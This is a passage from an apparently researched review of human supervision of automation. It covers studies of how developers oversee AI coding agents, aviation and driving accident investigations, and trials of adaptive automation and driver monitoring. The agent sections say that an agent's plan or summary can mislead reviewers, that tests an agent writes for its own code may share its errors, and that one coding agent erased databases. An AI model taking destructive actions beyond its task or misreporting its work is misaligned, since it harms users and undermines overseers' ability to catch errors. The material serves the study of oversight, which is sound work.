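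The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not entirely independent. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them every day. Most had programmed for at least seven years.

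The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning as it went along. They supervised it beforehand by writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces, and afterwards by reviewing the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that splitting up the work made watching unnecessary, because each piece was simple and soon finished.

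When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it through an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. Correcting the agent partway through did not always work. One developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Reviewing was hard for a reason that Endsley's account of passive processing would predict. Developers had not written the code, so they did not know it well. One spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, it might also have changed something else, so the developer had to review the code again. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

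- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut removes the check where the developer most needs it. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found it all plausible, and released it. Another became more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. Such agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if both tend to misread the same request.

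Developers used the shortcuts more for some work than for others. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes they would soon throw away. Matching effort to the stakes in this way is not complacency, and Moray and Inagaki would recommend it.

The interviews don't show how well any of this works, because the researchers did not check how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 had enough experience to know that agents make mistakes. Less experienced users may check less, or check the wrong things.

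### Approvals and interruptions

Usage records cover far more people than interviews but give less detail about what each person was doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can also let it act without asking, and can interrupt it at any time.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
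|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. "Newer" means fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The approval figure for experienced users applies at 750 sessions.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but stepped in more often. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised, not necessarily stopped supervising. Their reasons for interrupting partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 percent), which usually requires some understanding of what it is doing. Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing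 too much, which a user could notice without following the work closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite field observations and a survey by Huang and colleagues in which experienced developers kept steering agents and editing their output because they considered first attempts unreliable.

The figures are good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but weaker evidence that they supervise just as much. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Users who stopped approving each step would probably interrupt somewhat more often even if they paid no closer attention, because they could no longer catch a mistake by refusing to approve it.

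The comparison also depends on how many actions each turn contains. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, their interruption rate of 9 percent per turn is equivalent to 4.5 percent per turn of the beginners' length, slightly below the beginners' rate. Anthropic does not report the rate per action.

Self-selection is as much of a problem here as it is with partly automated cars. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been confident from the start, while more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session onwards.

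People were also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87 percent of agents' actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic had its own model classify the actions and could not see whether someone reviewed the work later.

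Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a similar pattern in 2026 data from companies that use Claude Code. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, counted supervision as low if the user was active for no more than 30 percent of a turn. Supervision was low in 9 percent of ordinary turns but in 83 percent of the longest one in a thousand.

Turn length alone may explain much of that difference. Six minutes of user activity is 60 percent of a 10-minute turn but only 6 percent of a 94-minute one. The measure also leaves out time that users spend reading without typing. Some long turns consisted mostly of waiting for other software to finish, which nobody needs to watch.

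The amount of code is a greater concern. Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines on average, which would take almost 20 hours to read at ten lines a minute. Few people will do that, so most have to depend on tests, summaries or samples. In the 2025 interviews, small tasks kept reviewing manageable, but that may change as people give agents longer tasks.

None of these records measures the careful review after a run that developers described as their main form of supervision. Users may approve every action without reading it, or approve nothing in advance but read every line before using the result. Even a record of every approval would not reliably show how carefully someone supervises. If 2 percent of an agent's proposals are harmful, a perfect supervisor still approves 98 percent of all proposals, which is close to the 100 percent that a careless one approves.

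### How far the comparison with an autopilot holds

Reviewing an agent's code is like watching an autopilot because the reviewer didn't do the work, and so may understand it less well than its author would. The agent's summary can also mislead the reviewer, as the stuck level sensor misled operators at the water treatment plant, because it is the easiest thing to read and is usually right.

The main difference between supervising a car and reviewing an AI agent's code is the time available. A driver who looks up too late cannot stop the traffic to think, whereas a developer can leave the code until the next morning, run it in a test environment or ask a colleague. Takeover times and time budgets therefore have little relevance to ordinary code review. The vigilance decrement may also matter less, because reviewers can take breaks and set their own pace, although someone who has to approve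 a long series of requests is closer to Mackworth's participants.

This advantage disappears when an agent acts on something outside the test environment. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a coding agent that erased databases. By the time anyone reviews such an action, the damage is done. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions taken through its service for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because agents act quickly, even this small share can amount to many actions. Pausing helps only if the agent stops before those actions, so someone has to identify them in advance.

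Before an agent starts work, developers can limit which files it may change and discuss its plan, whereas the driver of a partly automated car mainly chooses when to switch the system on. An agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions work somewhat like takeover requests, but an agent asks only when it detects that something is unclear, so it will not ask if it has confidently misunderstood the task.

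Many of an agent's errors therefore raise no alarm. Tests are the nearest equivalent, and a failed test does tell the developer where to look. A passed test is less informative than developers' shortcuts assume. Suppose that 5 percent of an agent's changes contain a serious error, that the tests catch 80 percent of these errors, and that correct code always passes. Out of 1,000 changes, 950 are correct and 10 faulty ones also pass. The chance that a change which has passed is faulty is

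10 / (950 + 10) = 0.0104, or about 1 percent

The tests have reduced the risk to about a fifth of what it was, but someone who accepts 500 changes that passed them without reading the changes will still let in about five serious errors. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. If the tests then catch only 40 percent of errors, 30 of every 980 changes that pass, or about 3 percent, will contain a serious error.

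Agents also make errors much more often than autopilots do, which may help the people supervising them. Developers in the interviews expected mistakes because they had often seen them. An agent's reliability also changes from one task to the next, and variable reliability helped people catch failures in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. If agents improve until a developer goes months without finding a serious error, that developer will have far more to check than the plant operator did and just as little reason to keep checking.

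## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure, often using data on the controls, the instruments and sometimes the supervisor's gaze, recorded several times a second. Their reports are useful because researchers cannot run experiments in which a supervisor's mistake might kill someone, and records of everyday use rarely include a serious failure. The failures in these reports vary considerably, and researchers' retellings sometimes differ from the original accounts.

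### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time since the engine failed to speed up | Event |
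|---|---|
| 1 min 32 s | The engine flames out |
| 2 min 33 s | The autopilot has turned the control wheel 22.9° left, as far as it can |
| 2 min 48 s | The wings pass through level and the aircraft starts banking right |
| 3 min 23 s | The bank reaches 23° |
| 3 min 40 s | The bank reaches 64° and the captain disconnects the autopilot |
| 4 min 13 s | The aircraft has fallen more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds |
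| 6 min 3 s | The aircraft is back under control at about 9,600 feet |

With little thrust on one side, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot did not control the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left. When it could not turn the wheel any further, the aircraft began to roll.

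The captain was watching the airspeed fall dangerously and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to centre within a few seconds and the aircraft rolled onto its back. In cloud, the pilots saw their attitude indicators spin and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

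The NTSB concluded that the captain had been outside the "control loop" for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. It named his preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

This is strong evidence for Endsley's point about changed feedback. A captain flying by hand would have had to hold the wheel further and further over, and would have felt the imbalance grow. The autopilot camouflaged the imbalance, to use Bainbridge's term. Almost the only sign of it was the wheel's position, which the captain's regular scan of the instruments did not include.

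Hidden feedback is only part of the explanation. For the last 52 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator the captain was watching, showed a growing bank to the right. The captain was concentrating hard on one problem rather than daydreaming or tiring of dull monitoring.

Fatigue is harder to rule out. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and the captain had slept for only about two hours during the flight. The NTSB decided that fatigue had not impaired the captain, who was alert to the engine trouble and the falling airspeed. But tiredness could explain why the captain overlooked the steep bank. The first officer had rested for less of the flight yet noticed both the airspeed and the bank, which is better evidence for the NTSB's view.

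Researchers have retold the accident inaccurately. Kaber and Endsley place it in 1989 and attribute it to Air China, a different airline. In their version, the pilot did not know about the engine problem until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft recovered seconds before it would have hit the ocean. Wickens uses the accident as an example of failing to monitor engine thrust. According to the NTSB, however, the flight engineer and captain noticed the problem before the engine flamed out, and the autopilot worked until the captain disconnected it. The crew lost track of the aircraft's attitude because they were dealing with the engine, so a better engine warning would probably not have helped.

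### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA, gives this sequence:

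| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 min | The aircraft, which was at 35,000 feet, reaches about 38,000 |
| About 1 min 40 s | The captain returns; the stall warning stops after 54 seconds |
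| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling it up. The crew never identified the stall aloud, although they said they no longer understood what was happening.

The crew had about 46 seconds to prevent the stall, which is less time than the table suggests. The BEA thought that once the stall had fully developed, only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

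Wickens lists this crash among cases where people could not cope when automation failed. "Lost awareness" fairly describes the crew's state, but at least three other things contributed to it.

**Startle** is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense event that can briefly disrupt movement and thought. The BEA gave it a major role in destabilising the aircraft, and it may well explain the abrupt first movements of the controls. It explains the whole four minutes less well, because the captain also failed to diagnose the stall, and he was out of the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected.

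**Unreliable instruments.** The airspeed displays were wrong for 29 to 61 seconds, depending on the display. The pilots still had valid altitude and pitch readings, but may not have known which instruments to believe. The stall warning made this worse. Its designers had made it stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because they considered the readings it used invalid below that speed. It therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst, and started again when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

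Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, or flying the aircraft by hand there. This was a gap in training rather than a loss of manual skill.

It is unclear how much the crew's earlier supervision of the autopilot mattered. The speed readings failed suddenly, whereas on the China Airlines flight the autopilot had masked a growing fault. The co-pilots were also still following the flight, and had turned slightly to avoid bad weather two minutes before the failure.

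Automation made the situation harder to understand once the autopilot was off. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The automatic trim moved the tail surface to a strongly nose-up setting and left it there. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and came back, and may have encouraged the co-pilot to pull up. The crash is therefore better evidence about sudden handovers and confusing displays than about the effects of long monitoring.

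### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's 2019 report lists what the system did:

| Time before impact | Self-driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle |
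| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and finds that it can no longer steer around her |
| 0.2 s | Starts to slow the car and sounds an alert |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also made the car wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own automatic braking while their system was in use.

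The operator looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and a television programme was streaming on their phone. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

At about 40 mph, the car travelled less than 4 metres between the alert and the impact. The alert came too late for anyone to act on, so Herzberg's safety depended on the operator noticing her without it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the impact.

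The NTSB called the operator's long looks away from the road a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's defence of sparse checking does little to justify the operator's behaviour, because watching the road was the main part of the job and looking away for several seconds at 40 mph is too long even if failures are rare.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber filmed them but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second person from its test cars. That person could have kept the operator alert and handled other tasks. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight, poor risk assessment and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

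These findings are consistent with the finding about the phone, which explains why this operator missed Herzberg. The company's decisions allowed an operator to keep looking away without anyone stepping in, and made so much depend on one person doing a job that people are known to do badly.

### Two Fords on hands-free driving

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved.

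| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 mph (limit 70) | 72 mph (limit 45) |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 s | About 5 s |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | Mostly on the navigation screen | Towards the windscreen, probably at a phone |
| Car's assessment of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
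| People killed | 1 | 2 |

Both cars had a camera that tracked the driver's gaze, and both classified the driver as attentive just before the crash. In San Antonio, the system gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The driver looked at the navigation screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, glancing up briefly in between. The NTSB puts the total time spent looking at the road in the last five seconds at 0.4 seconds in one passage and about 1 second in another.

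Drivers are especially likely to miss something unexpected in such short glances. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving. Participants missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard. The San Antonio driver was on a quiet highway at 9:48 p.m. and had little reason to expect a stopped car.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver's eyes as directed at the windscreen for all five seconds. But a photograph it took two seconds before the impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it.

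The cars' sensors did no better. BlueCruise's cruise control was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because Ford feared it would mistake signs and bridges for cars. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, and with too little confidence to trigger automatic braking. The San Antonio car did not save the equivalent data.

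Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the design. The cruise control did what Ford had designed it to do, and the driver still needed to take over. Researchers who count only equipment malfunctions as automation failures would leave out both crashes.

### Whether the automation was to blame

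The NTSB said that over-reliance on automation played a part in both Ford crashes. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for what the drivers were looking at.

The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 legal limit. The driver had also used cannabis, was travelling 27 mph over the speed limit and was probably using a phone. Any of these can cause a crash in an ordinary car. About 30 percent of US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment. Ford responded by pointing to the driver's impairment, according to a news report by David Shepardson.

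The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication, so the case against automation is stronger there. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and looking away is dangerous then too. In a simulator study by William Horrey and Wickens, cited by the NTSB, manual drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After looking for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. Automation may lead drivers to look away more, as the pooled studies of partly automated driving suggest, but one crash is not enough to tell whether this driver would have done so anyway.

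Another driver, who was controlling her speed by hand, had swerved around the same stopped car moments earlier. She can't serve as a control for the Ford driver, because the two differed in many ways, including what they were looking at, and two people are far too few for a comparison.

The China Airlines accident supports a firmer conclusion about automation because the mechanism can be checked. The flight recorder shows the autopilot turning the control wheel, and the aircraft's design shows that the autopilot could not use the rudder. A pilot flying by hand would have had to make those corrections, and the autopilot removed the information the pilot would have gained from making them. We can't be certain that the captain would have avoided the roll if he had been flying by hand.

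### The rescues that nobody counts

Accident reports also can't show how often supervision fails. Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. The NTSB thinks such data are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven.

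Comparing whole fleets is more informative. The NTSB describes an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. This is evidence against a large safety benefit, but it does not show that partial automation increases crashes.

A more basic problem is that investigators mostly study failures that ended badly. Suppose automation fails 1,000 times, 10 of those failures end in accidents, and the supervisor had lost track of the situation in 8 of the 10. Those 8 cases are evidence that losing track is dangerous only if supervisors lost track in a smaller share of the 990 failures that ended safely.

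| Supervisors who had lost track in the 990 safe cases | Accident rate among those who lost track | Accident rate among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 792 (80%) | 8 in 800, or 1% | 2 in 200, or 1% |
| 99 (10%) | 8 in 107, or 7.5% | 2 in 893, or 0.2% |

The 10 accident reports would be identical in both rows, even though losing track makes no difference to the risk in the first row and makes an accident about 33 times as likely in the second.

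Investigators sometimes find similar events that ended safely. The same engine on the China Airlines 747 had lost thrust on two flights in the four days before the accident. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight. The NTSB took this as proof that a crew had enough time to respond. After the Air France crash, the BEA examined 13 earlier events in which similar Airbus aircraft temporarily lost their airspeed readings. None of the aircraft crashed, and apart from some deliberate descents, the crews generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude.

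These comparisons show that the initial faults did not make an accident inevitable, but they leave unclear how the successful crews' thinking differed. Some may have understood the fault immediately, while others may have been just as confused but left the controls alone until the readings returned.

### Judging with knowledge of the outcome

Anyone who reads an accident report knows which facts turned out to matter. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

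A timeline has a similar effect. In the China Airlines table, the control wheel's movement to 22.9° stands out as a warning. In the cockpit, during an engine failure, it was one of dozens of things to look at and lay outside the captain's regular scan. Still, the captain's training manual contained the instruction to centre the wheel with the rudder after losing an engine on autopilot, so the NTSB's criticism does not rest on hindsight alone.

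The NTSB's judgement that the Philadelphia driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond deserves the same caution. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles, possibly revealing them only at the last moment. The module that logs vehicles ahead saved only two seconds of data before the crash, so the NTSB could not tell when the view had cleared. The NTSB also based its judgement partly on what an attentive driver could have done at 45 mph, but this driver was travelling at 72 mph and had at most five seconds to respond, perhaps far fewer.

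Investigators can reduce this bias by establishing what a person could see and knew at each moment, as the NTSB did with sight lines and gaze data. They can also examine how other people who didn't know the outcome responded to the same information. Endsley and Rodgers did something similar by showing controllers re-creations of real incidents, and many of those controllers missed the errors too.

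### When "lost awareness" explains nothing

Endsley reports in the conference slides *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88 percent of the airline accidents linked to human error between 1989 and 1992. Accident researcher Sidney Dekker objects to this kind of claim.

In a 2004 paper, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" often replace one label with another, which is close to the circularity Billings had warned of in 1995. Dekker adds that people who lose awareness of one thing are always aware of something else, so "lost awareness" means only that they did not know what the investigator knows now. The phrase can also sound like an accusation that the person carelessly failed in a duty to stay aware.

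In its Ford report, the NTSB attributes the San Antonio driver's failure to respond partly to over-reliance on automation. It defines over-reliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. Under the first part of that definition, over-reliance can't explain why the driver failed to monitor the system, because failing to monitor is part of what the term means. To explain the failure, we would need to know what the driver believed about BlueCruise, but the driver declined an NTSB interview.

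Endsley replies that investigators should treat lost awareness as the start of an explanation and go on to ask which level of awareness failed and why. In a separate reply to the critics in 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance and have a large body of evidence about what affects awareness.

Endsley's account of a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how a crew can lose track of what an automated system is doing. The crew of a Boeing 757 wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled R. They entered R in the flight computer, but in its database R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali, and the crew took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back towards their course. Throughout this time, the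 aircraft was descending towards mountains. The computer's display clearly showed their sideways position but not the terrain.

Besides reporting that the crew lost awareness, this account identifies what they did not know, what they were attending to instead, and which features of the labels and display misled them. Engineers could change those features, and researchers could test whether the changes help. The account also largely meets Dekker's demand to describe the situation as the crew saw it. Without such details, the 88 percent figure is of little use, because almost any human error can be described as a failure to perceive, understand or predict something.

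Endsley's reply works less well for accidents than for experiments, because nobody can pause an accident to ask SAGAT questions. Without separate evidence, investigators have to infer awareness from what people did, which brings back the circularity. The Air France crew provided such evidence by saying that they did not understand what was happening. Gaze recordings can also help, but they are less direct. The Philadelphia driver's gaze was on the road, but that alone does not show whether the driver understood what was happening.

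## Trials of ways to keep supervisors ready

Ford's cameras classified both drivers as attentive just before their cars hit stationary vehicles, so monitoring supervisors' attention does not guarantee that they are ready. Designers can also leave people more of the work, warn them earlier, train them on failures, or build machines that can reach a safe state on their own.

### Leaving people part of the work

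The simplest way to keep people involved is to automate less. The experiments on degree of automation support this for people new to a task. A newer study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), also supports it. Each participant used one of two aids for simulated air traffic control. When the aid missed a conflict between aircraft, people with the less automated version resolved it faster. But the employer gives up some of the benefit of automation in every routine case to get better performance in the rare failures.

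Another option is to switch the automation off now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Over three half-hour sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. For the remaining participants, the automation stayed on throughout.

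In the first 40 minutes of the 90-minute experiment, all the groups caught few of the automation's failures. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more failures once the automation was running again. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it cannot show how often people would need to repeat the manual period in a real job.

It is also unclear why the period of manual control helped. It may have refreshed people's knowledge of the engine display. But it made them responsible for every engine fault instead of only the few that the automation missed, so faults would have seemed more common and more worth looking for. If that is the reason, showing people extra faults might work as well as giving them back the task.

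Practising by hand on the real system has its own risks. Suppose the operator of the water treatment plant runs the valve by hand for an hour a week, and a slip causes a spill once in every 1,000 hours of manual control. Practice would then cause one spill about every 19 years. If the level sensor sticks every eight months, it sticks about 29 times in those 19 years, so the practice is worthwhile if it prevents more than one of the resulting overflows. For a system that fails once in 10 million hours, almost any risk from practising would be greater than the risk it removes, so a simulator is the better place to practise. Airlines use both simulators and real flights for practice, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

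### Automation that adapts to the person

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to whether someone needs the practice. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, distinguish adaptable automation, which the operator adjusts, from adaptive automation, which changes automatically with the operator's state or the situation. The 1996 experiment used missed failures as a trigger, but that works only if failures are frequent enough to count. Some researchers have therefore tried using signals from the body as the trigger.

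In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019), Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested a system that gave air traffic controllers more to do when their vigilance dropped. Fourteen professional Italian controllers each supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport for two 45-minute periods. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, a computer calculated an index of vigilance from scalp electrodes and could change the level of automation every five minutes. If the index had mostly been low, controllers had to resolve predicted conflicts themselves, the screen highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for a while, and questions about the traffic appeared. Full automation returned once the index had recovered.

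Between the first five minutes and the last, the index fell by 49.9 percent with fixed automation and by 21.4 percent with adaptive automation. According to the index, controllers' vigilance was low 39 percent of the time with adaptive automation, compared with 60 percent with fixed automation. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner with the adaptive system. They rated their workload slightly higher with it (43 compared with 38), but this difference was not significant, and they did not report significantly less mind wandering.

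These results show that the system affected the index, but not that it made controllers more ready to step in. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure how well the controllers did their job, because the controllers had almost nothing to do under full automation. The index is also open to the same objection as the one Sebastiani and colleagues used, because the controllers answered questions about the traffic only in the part of the calibration run that counted as high vigilance. Reducing the automation brought up similar questions, so the index may have risen because the controllers were answering them. The highlighting could also explain why they looked at new aircraft sooner.

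Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their system with one that reduced the automation at random times, so regular spells of manual work, with no electrodes, might have worked just as well. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented the algorithm behind the index, which is another reason for an independent trial.

Ideally, the automation would respond to how well the operator understands the situation, but bodily signals currently reveal little about that. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, recorded 31 people's brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, eye movements and skin responses during a 24-minute flight task, which they stopped 12 times to ask SAGAT-style questions. They then tried to predict people's scores from the recordings. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is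 no better than guessing the average. The predictions scored 0.36 for awareness overall, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. Even at 0.36, the typical error was 80 percent as large as it would be from guessing the average.

### Who decides when control changes hands

Adaptive automation can take over a person's task without asking, or suggest the change and let them decide. It can also show or hide its reasons. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested both choices with 24 US Army aviators, who had to respond to warning lights, set radios, keep a target centred and balance fuel tanks at the same time. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate was too high, the system automated a task or suggested doing so. When it was too low, the system returned a task to the aviator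 or suggested returning one.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks. Changes were forced in two blocks and voluntary in the other two, and one block of each pair included an extra panel. The panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change. The researchers paused each block to ask SAGAT questions, scored from 0 to 1.

| Average score | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary |
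|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Comprehension | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Projection | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Aviators understood the situation considerably better when they made the changes themselves, though they perceived slightly less. Some of the gain may come from memory, because one comprehension question asked which tasks the system had automated during the round, and that is easier to remember for aviators who made the changes themselves. Voluntary changes did not significantly increase workload, despite the extra decisions.

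Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness, and they advise the Army to leave such displays off during demanding flying. Most of their averages contradict that conclusion. Aviators scored 0.63 on projection with the panel and 0.29 without it. They also did better with the panel on the warning lights and on a measure of how efficiently they handled several tasks at once (0.80 compared with 0.63), and they rated their workload about the same. Only comprehension was clearly lower with the panel. The researchers had reversed the performance scores so that a high number meant a high workload, but they then seem to have mistakenly read high numbers as good performance.

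Interpreted this way, the trial's results mostly agree with those of earlier trials. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, found a general trend towards better awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people could see more of what the automation was doing and why. In six of those experiments, however, people were responding to the automation's proposals, which gave them a reason to read its explanations. Someone watching a process may not have that reason.

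The Army trial did not test readiness directly. After voluntary changes, aviators spent less time looking at tasks the system had automated, though the difference was significant only for the fuel task. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, but they had set the automation to perform at only about 80 percent, so the aviators could also have been complacent. To tell which, they would have had to make the automation fail and see who noticed.

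### Checking where drivers look

Partly automated cars check on the driver with sensors in the steering wheel, a camera that tracks gaze, or both. If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually shows a message, then adds sounds or vibration. Some cars eventually slow down and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip, a restriction designers call a lockout.

In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 of these systems. To earn the top rating, a system had to monitor both gaze and hands, escalate its reminders quickly, and use a lockout if the driver did not respond. IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings are based on design, so they do not measure how many crashes better safeguards would prevent.

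Drivers can satisfy a badly chosen rule without watching the road. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the Ford system's five-second count, so a driver could look away for 4.9 of every 5.1 seconds, or 96 percent of the time, without hearing a warning. This is harder when the system adds up the time spent looking away. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests whether a car warns drivers whose glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period.

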